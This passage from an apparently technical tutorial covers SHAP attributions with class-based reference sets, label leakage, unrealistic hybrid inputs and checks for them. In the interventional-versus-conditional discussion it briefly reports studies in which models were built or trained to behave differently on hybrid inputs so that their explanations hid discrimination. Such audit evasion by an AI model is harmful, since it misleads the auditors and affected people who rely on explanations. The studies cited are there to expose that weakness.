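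With the same approach, we can also ask why a case belongs to class k and not class l by using references near the border, where the two classes have equal scores and no other class scores higher. Suppose a picture's cat score is 3 points above its dog score, while a typical dog's cat score is 4 points below its dog score. With typical dogs as references, the attributions of the gap add up to 7, which covers everything that distinguishes this cat from a dog. With border cases, they add up to 3, which covers only what took the picture past the tie. Border cases are better for questions about a close decision, if the data contain enough of them.

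### Do the outputs still add up?

The centred logits of any input add up to zero. By linearity, each feature's attributions must also add up to zero across the outputs, so a feature that raises one class has to lower others by the same total amount. Hentschel warns that using a different background set for each class can break this rule.

Whether they do depends on how the analyst uses them. Write φ_c(k) for a feature's attribution for output c against references from class k. For any single class of references, the sum of φ_c(k) over all outputs is zero. If every output uses the same weights w_k, the order of the sums can be exchanged:

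sum over c of [ sum over k of w_k × φ_c(k) ] = sum over k of w_k × [ sum over c of φ_c(k) ] = 0.

An average over all the class sets therefore keeps the rule for any weights that are the same for every output. The exchange fails if the weights depend on the output, as when an analyst explains the cat score against every class except cats and the dog score against every class except dogs.

The earlier additive example shows the difference. Let the score for class A, the first class in that example, be x1 + x2, and let the score for class B be -(x1 + x2). The explained case is again (3, 3).

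| Background | Output A: features 1, 2 | Output B: features 1, 2 | Sum over outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A for both outputs | 3, −1 | −3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Class B for both outputs | −1, 3 | 1, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Equal average for both outputs | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Class B for output A, class A for output B | −1, 3 | −3, 1 | −4, 4 |

In the last row, feature 1 lowers the scores of both classes and feature 2 raises both, which is impossible for two scores that are exact opposites. Each explanation is correct for its own question, and they contradict each other only when someone reads them as parts of one account.

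An analyst can exclude the predicted class without causing this problem. If a picture's predicted class is cat, the analyst can use the same non-cats to explain its cat, dog and rabbit scores, and the rule holds for that picture. The next picture may have a different predicted class and so a different background, which makes the pictures difficult to compare but does not affect the sum within each one.

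Kernel SHAP's feature selection can keep a feature's attributions from summing to zero across outputs, even with a shared background, because it picks features separately for each output. Hentschel restored the zero sums by turning feature selection off.

### When the label chooses the background

If the references depend on the class of the case being explained, the explanation can reveal that class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) studies a related problem, called label leakage, in methods that explain the score of one chosen class. If the chosen class is the true label, the method can rank the evidence for that label first and the evidence against it last. Someone who sees only the top features may then predict the label better than someone who sees all of them.

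Jethani and colleagues give the example of a discharge note in which a patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out the word "denies", a patient with a 55% chance of returning to hospital might seem to have an 80% chance.

They tested seven common methods on heart recordings, images of the retina and discharge notes. A second model, trained to work with incomplete inputs, predicted the label from the top-ranked features alone. On all three datasets, for many of the methods, this model predicted better from some of the features than from all of them. Error in the second model could explain part of this gain. But the gain was much smaller for two methods that cannot, on average, leak the label, so leakage was probably the main cause.

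Their experiments did not select backgrounds by class, but the two-feature model from the start of this section can show whether the same thing happens when backgrounds are selected that way. The output is always the probability of class 1, and the references come from the class opposite to the true label. For the case (1, 0), both labels are equally likely. If the true label is 1, the references come from class 0 and feature 1 ranks first. A reader who knows only that feature 1 equals 1 would put the chance of class 1 at 70%. If the true label is 0, feature 2 ranks first, and a reader who knows only that feature 2 equals 0 would put the chance of class 0 at 70%. The top feature favors the correct label both times, although the two features together don't favor either label.

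The table extends this to all four cases. It gives the average logarithm of the probability that a reader would assign to the true label, so values closer to zero are better. A score of exactly 0.5 counts as a prediction of class 1.

| What the reader sees | Average log-probability of the true label |
|---|---|
| Both features | −0.51 |
| Top feature, references from the class opposite to the true label | −0.40 |
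| Top feature, references from the class opposite to the prediction | −0.61 |

Leakage can therefore come from the background alone. Choosing the references by predicted class removes this leakage on average, because the prediction depends only on the features. This agrees with a proof by Jethani and colleagues that an explanation computed from the input alone cannot beat the full input on average.

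They also prove that such an explanation can still make the predicted class look too likely in individual cases, and this also applies to the background. For the case (1, 0), the prediction is class 1, the references come from class 0, and feature 1 ranks first whatever the true label. A reader who sees only that feature would think class 1 had a 70% chance, when the model gives it 50%. The complete explanation corrects this impression because it starts at 0.34, adds 0.28, subtracts 0.12 and ends at 0.50. The risk is mainly with short lists that leave out the base value and the features that count against the predicted class.

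*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* used the true label to choose references, taking tumour-free ones for slides known to contain a tumour, and then measured how quickly the top patches led to the right answer. This probably inflated the results only slightly, if at all, since the plain gradient did about as well without references. But a hospital could not choose references this way for a new patient because it would not yet know the diagnosis.

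A bank that investigates an old default can safely use the label, because it already knows the outcome and is not using the explanation to predict it. For new applicants, the simplest protection is to use the same output and the same reference class for everyone, such as the risk of default compared with people who paid. The background then depends on neither the applicant's label nor the model's prediction. Jethani and colleagues likewise find it useful to explain one fixed class when the goal is to learn what raises or lowers its probability, as when chemists want to know which parts of a molecule stop bacteria from growing.

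## When does replacement data from another class stop being meaningful?

Every comparison with another class depends on the model's scores for hybrid inputs, which may never occur in reality. For example, if every member of class A is (0, 0) and every member of class B is (1, 1), no real case is a hybrid. The model's output is its score for class B, which is 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1).

Explaining (1, 1) against (0, 0) requires the scores of two hybrids, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The data contain neither, so nothing in training determines what the model does with them. The Shapley formula gives

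feature 1: [ 1 + f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) ] / 2, and feature 2: [ 1 + f(0, 1) − f(1, 0) ] / 2.

| What the model does | f(1, 0) | f(0, 1) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses only feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Requires both features | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three models agree on every real case, and each row describes its own model correctly. But someone who wants to know which feature separates class B from class A gets an answer that depends on which model training happened to produce. The sum rule can't reveal the problem, because the attributions add up to 1 in every row.

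References from class B avoid the hybrids, but they are identical to the case, so both features get 0. A balanced mix of classes only halves the numbers in the table. If the software replaces both features together, it creates no hybrids and gives the pair 1, which is the most detailed attribution the data support.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a more general limit. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the models that could have produced the prediction to a less complex set. Shapley explanations are not informative when the model could be any decision tree, but they are when the tree is shallow. So a reader can learn little about the model from a single explanation without also having some assurance that the model is simple, or explanations for a whole region of inputs.

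### Six conditions that break the comparison

Real data are rarely as extreme as two points, but several conditions cause the same problem. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) documents it for dependent features, misaligned images, and hybrids that the model misclassifies. For features that exist only for some classes, differences between sites, and irrelevant classes, this section relies on reasoning and invented examples.

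The most familiar case in which replacement data stops being meaningful is when features depend strongly on each other. Frye and colleagues trained a network to classify abalone, a shellfish, as younger or older than the median age from eight physical measurements. Four weights and three lengths rise and fall together, so replacing only some of them can combine the length of a large animal with the weight of a small one. The researchers averaged each feature's attribution for the true class over the data, which should give the feature's share of the model's accuracy. With interventional replacement, one measurement got a large negative share, which would suggest that the model does better without it. The shares were positive with conditional replacement.

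Differences between the classes can create this dependence between features. In the two-point data, neither feature varies within a class, yet across the whole dataset each feature predicts the other perfectly. Replacing one feature with its value from the opposite class therefore always produces a combination that never occurs in the data. If the two classes are equally common, drawing the replacement from the whole dataset would produce such a combination only half the time, so a class-conditional background set can make the problem worse.

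Replacement values from another class are also harder to interpret when some features exist only for certain classes. Suppose a model sorts property listings into flats and houses. Only flats have a floor number and only houses have a garden area, so the file stores −1 where a field doesn't apply. Replacing some of a seventh-floor flat's values with those of a house produces some listings with both a floor number and a garden, and others with neither. The floor number's attribution then mixes the effect of being on the seventh floor with the effect of having a floor number at all. Taking the replacement values from other flats isolates the effect of being on the seventh floor.

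For images and time series, a feature is usually a position, and the same position can hold different things in two inputs. Frye and colleagues explained a network that classified handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Their hybrids of two digits contained scattered fragments of both, and the network gave informative scores only when a hybrid kept most of the explained digit's pixels. The interventional attributions spread faintly over the whole digit area, while the conditional ones highlighted the pen strokes.

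Impossible hybrids can be common in time series, even when the case and the reference come from the same class. Suppose every ten-second recording contains exactly one brief event at a random moment, and a hybrid takes its first five seconds from the case and the rest from a reference. The hybrid has a one in four chance of containing two events and a one in four chance of containing none, so half of these hybrids are impossible.

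Replacing larger units reduces the damage. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) groups variables that depend on each other, splits each group's series where its distribution changes, and treats each resulting block as one feature. On synthetic data with known patterns, it scored 24.4% higher than the best competing method at recovering them. Blocks keep a pattern in one piece but don't line it up with the corresponding pattern in the reference.

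Mixing features from two classes can also produce points that look like a third. Frye and colleagues created 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the outliers, the first five features were close to one value and the other fifteen close to the other. An isolation forest, a standard method for detecting unusual points, classified every point correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should rank the first five features highest. With interventional replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed to do this at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Far fewer failed with conditional replacement.

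The errors arose because the forest scores a hybrid of two normal points, one near 0 and the other near 1, as an outlier. The averaging result from earlier suggests a simpler remedy than conditional replacement, which is to use only the normal points closest to the outlier as the background. If an outlier has five features near 0 and fifteen near 1, only the first five differ from normal points near 1, so they should get almost the whole total against that background. Against normal points near 0, the other fifteen differ and get it instead. The full background averages these two incompatible explanations, while a background of normal points near 1 would probably give the right one. CF-SHAP's nearest neighbours, described earlier, would have the same advantage.

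A hybrid of two classes can belong to a third class and still be meaningful. Suppose a model classifies vehicles by their number of wheels and whether they have an engine, and someone swaps some of a car's features for a bicycle's. One hybrid has two wheels and an engine, which makes it a motorbike, and a model trained on motorbikes should score it sensibly. The other has four wheels and no engine, and its score is in doubt because the training data may contain nothing like it. Using the motorbike hybrid does, however, make the explanation of the car depend partly on how the model distinguishes cars from motorbikes.

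Differences between sites or instruments can look like differences between classes. Suppose a model adds a measure of lesion size to the brightness of a scan, and a patient has a lesion size of 3 and a brightness of 2. Healthy patients from the same hospital have values of 1 and 2, so comparing the patient with them gives lesion size an attribution of 2 and brightness an attribution of 0. Healthy patients from another hospital, which has a darker scanner, have values of 1 and 0, so comparing the patient with them gives both features an attribution of 2. The attribution to brightness describes the model correctly and exposes a flaw in it, but a doctor could mistake it for evidence of disease. References from the patient's own hospital suit the doctor, while an auditor looking for such flaws should include references from both hospitals.

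Averaging over many irrelevant classes can hide the comparison that matters. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes labels a photograph as a husky, and we want to know why it didn't choose wolf. The eyes have an attribution of 0.6 against wolves and 0 against the other 998 classes. The fur has an attribution of 0.5 against the 900 classes without fur and 0 against the other 99, including wolves. In an equal average over all 999 alternatives, the fur gets 0.45 and the eyes get 0.0006. Most of the hybrid images behind that average combine a husky with something unrelated, such as a teapot or a bridge, and the model's scores for them are hard to interpret.

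### Are unrealistic hybrids a mistake?

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should use such inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes the choice between interventional and conditional replacement as a "catch-22". Its example against interventional replacement is a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the first two. Replacing only the third can produce an input such as 2, 3 and 10, although 2 × 3 is 6. The training data contains no such inputs, so the model's score depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

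Kumar and colleagues also point out that people can exploit this. Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on hybrids, which made the models' explanations look fair.

Frye and colleagues showed something similar with census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's sex changed. The new network agreed with the original on more than 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate, but its average interventional attribution for sex was zero. The two networks' conditional explanations were similar. Frye and colleagues object to the zero because other features carry information about sex, so the new network can keep the original's bias.

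Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend interventional replacement using the same two-point data as above and a model that ignores the second feature. As in the hiring model that ignored lifting ability, conditional replacement still gives the unused feature half of the credit, which Janzing and colleagues consider a mistake. They distinguish a real object's properties from the numbers entered into a model. Even if two properties always agree in the world, an engineer can change one number without changing the other. On this view, a hybrid tests the model and doesn't have to resemble a real case.

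This defence is convincing for questions about the model's inputs. If changing the entry for sex doesn't change the output, an attribution of zero is correct. That zero doesn't show that men and women with the same qualifications get the same treatment, but an auditor can check this by comparing their scores directly. The defence is weaker when a reader takes "compared with class A" to mean compared with real members of class A, since the attributions may depend on inputs that belong to neither class.

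Janzing and colleagues' experiments don't settle the question. They used linear models and defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average. Interventional replacement came closer to this value than conditional replacement did, but that result was certain in advance because a linear model's interventional Shapley value equals that contribution by algebra. Linear models also extrapolate the same way everywhere, so hybrids don't cause problems for them.

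Aas, Jullum and Løland argued the opposite for risk management. In Sarpong and Commey's summary, they objected that interventional replacement tests the model where data never occur and gives implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) rejects both methods for questions about the world. In its salary example, one variable affects salary only through other variables, so interventional replacement gives it no credit. The paper's alternative also counts indirect effects but needs assumptions about what causes what.

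*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that most people use interventional replacement because the most common software packages do. Readers may not mind the hybrids. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study of fraud analysts, one version drew each replaced feature separately, which breaks even more of the links between features. The analysts rated that version the clearest, though a clear explanation can still mislead.

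### Conditional replacement within a class

An analyst who wants to avoid hybrids can restrict both the class and the values of the references. For reference class k, the value function becomes

v_k(S) = the average of f(R) over members R of class k that share the case's values for the features in S.

The model then scores only real members of class k, until S contains every feature and v_k(S) is f(x).

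The first problem is a shortage of matches. In the two-point data, class A has no member whose first feature is 1, so the average doesn't exist. The shortage is worst for the features that distinguish the classes, which a contrast is supposed to find. Suppose a case has ten yes-or-no features, each of which matches 70% of the members of its own class and 30% of the members of another, independently within each class. With 1,000 members in each class, about 168 members of its own class match on five given features, but only about two of the other class do. For nine features, the expected numbers are 40 and 0.02.

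Even with enough matches, the results may be of little use. Suppose the model gives every member of class A a score of 0 and the explained case a score of 1. Any average over members of class A is then 0, whichever features have to match. The value rises to 1 only when S contains every feature, so the Shapley formula divides the total equally among the features. With ten features, each gets 0.1, and the explanation doesn't show which ones matter more. Conditional replacement therefore works better with a background drawn from the whole dataset, or with classes whose scores overlap, than with well-separated classes.

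Software can estimate the missing averages, but only by adding assumptions. *RelShap* (2026) explains that some methods assume the features follow a normal distribution or a related one, and a poor fit can introduce dependencies that the data don't have. Frye and colleagues tried two kinds of neural network. One learns to generate the missing features and can be used with any model trained on the same data. The other learns to predict the explained model's average output from incomplete inputs. It must be retrained for each model, but it needed about a tenth as many runs of the explained model and was more accurate. On the abalone data, its mean squared error was 0.020, compared with 0.029 for the generating network and 0.065 for interventional replacement. These errors measure how far each estimate is from the model's score on the full input. The conditional average minimises this error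 by definition, so the results don't show that interventional replacement explains the model less well.

With separate background sets, the analyst has to do this work for each class, using only that class's data. Kumar and colleagues note that exact conditional values require 2^d distributions for d features. Ten features and ten classes would therefore require 10,240 distributions.

They also show that adding a copy of a feature changes conditional attributions. Suppose A and B are independent features that each equal 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns A × B. For the case (1, 1), A and B get 0.375 each. Now add a third feature, C, that always equals B and that the model ignores. A's conditional attribution rises to 0.417, and B and C get 0.167 each. Interventional replacement still gives A and B 0.375 each and C zero.

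*RelShap* attributes to Taufiq and colleagues a compromise that uses interventional replacement but discards hybrids that a second model classifies as unrealistic. The explanations then depend on the quality of that second model. In the two-point example, it should reject both hybrids, which would leave no way to divide the credit.

### Replacement values that favour one class

A model can associate even a neutral-looking value, such as zero, with one class. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this from a common test of attributions. The test replaces the time points of a series one group at a time, once from highest to lowest attribution and once in reverse. After each step, it records the model's probability for the class originally predicted. The score is the average gap between the two resulting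 probability curves, and it is positive if replacing the high-attribution points first lowers this probability more.

They applied the test to five attribution methods, two neural networks and four datasets, with 300 series from each class. They then calculated an adjusted score, which for two classes is

adjusted score = average score − ½ × | score for class 1 − score for class 0 |.

Because the two classes have equal numbers of series, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class scores, and the higher one can be calculated from the average. The table shows both class scores for one of the networks, with zeros as the replacement and attributions from occlusion, a form of feature ablation.

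| Dataset | Average score | Lower-scoring class | Higher-scoring class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |

On FordA, the average comes entirely from one class. Each class makes up about half the training data, so class imbalance can't be the reason. The fourth dataset has seven classes, and its score fell less, from 0.269 to 0.162.

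Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate certain replacement values with a class. If a flat stretch of zeros pushes a network towards class 0, replacing the important points of a class 0 series with zeros will not change the prediction, even if the attributions are correct. Zero was the average value in these standardised datasets, but that did not make it neutral. On the two Ford datasets, replacing points with 0.5 often gave better adjusted scores than replacing them with 0.

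The gap could also mean that the attributions really are worse for one class. To test this, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, created eight datasets with classes of equal size and a known pattern in each series. The pattern was either stronger or longer in class 1 than in class 0. The attributions located the pattern better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the replacement test favoured class 0 in six. For individual series, the average correlation between how well the attributions located the pattern and how well they scored on the replacement test ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

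So the attributions differed in quality between classes, but the replacement test usually pointed to the wrong class. The known locations are also an imperfect standard because, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge, a network may rely on the edge of a pattern. A faithful attribution would then leave out most of the pattern.

Anyone who uses such a test to compare background sets should report the score for each class and try several replacement values, as Baer and colleagues recommend. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* uses a test that chooses the replacement by class. It computes the mean series of every class and uses the one that the model scores lowest for the predicted class. This should push every prediction away from its original class, but a mean series has the same drawback as Proto's averaged input.

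### Checking the hybrids

An analyst can run four checks on a sample of the hybrids before trusting a contrast with another class. The sample should follow the Shapley formula's weighting, in which each number of kept features has the same total weight. It should leave out inputs that keep all or none of the features, since those are real cases. The table shows how each check would perform on the two-point example for the model that uses only feature 1.

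| Check | Result in the two-point example | Does it reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from each hybrid to the nearest real case | 1, compared with 0 between real cases of the same class | Yes |
| A classifier that separates hybrids from real cases | Perfect separation by a decision tree, none by a linear classifier | Only with a suitable classifier |
| Share of hybrids that the model assigns to a third class | 0%, because there are only two classes | No |
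| Agreement between per-class attributions | (1, 0) against class A and (0, 0) against class B | No |

For the distance check, the analyst puts the features on a common scale and finds the distance from each real case to its nearest neighbour. If 95% of those distances are below 0.4, for example, hybrids more than 0.4 from the nearest real case are suspect. The check works best with a moderate number of numerical features. Distances between raw images mean little, because shifting a picture by a few pixels can change most of its values.

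The analyst trains the separating classifier on equal numbers of hybrids and real cases, then measures its AUC on new ones. Half the real cases should come from the explained case's class and half from the reference class. A linear classifier fails in the two-point example because each feature has the same values in the hybrids as in the real cases, and only the combinations differ. An AUC near 0.5 therefore suggests that the hybrids are realistic only if the classifier can learn interactions. A high AUC shows that the hybrids are unrealistic, but not that the explained model handles them badly.

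Counting third-class predictions takes almost no extra work, because the model has already scored the hybrids. If 40% of the cat-dog hybrids are classified as rabbits, the analyst should look at some of them. With only two classes, a histogram of the scores is more useful. Frye and colleagues found their fabricated outliers by comparing the scores of hybrids with those of real points.

Agreement between per-class attributions is the hardest check to interpret. Attributions for different reference classes should often disagree, because each compares the input with a different class. Splitting the references from one class in two by hospital, year or instrument is more informative. If the attributions from the two halves differ by more than the sampling error, the class label doesn't fully describe the comparison.

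Another check, suggested by the opening example, is to retrain the model with a different random seed and explain the same case against the same references. This takes more compute than the other checks because it requires training. If the two models make similar predictions on real cases but give very different attributions, the explanation probably depends on inputs that the data don't cover. Using closer references or treating dependent features as one may help. If neither does, the analyst can still report how far the case's score is from the class average, without dividing the difference among the features.
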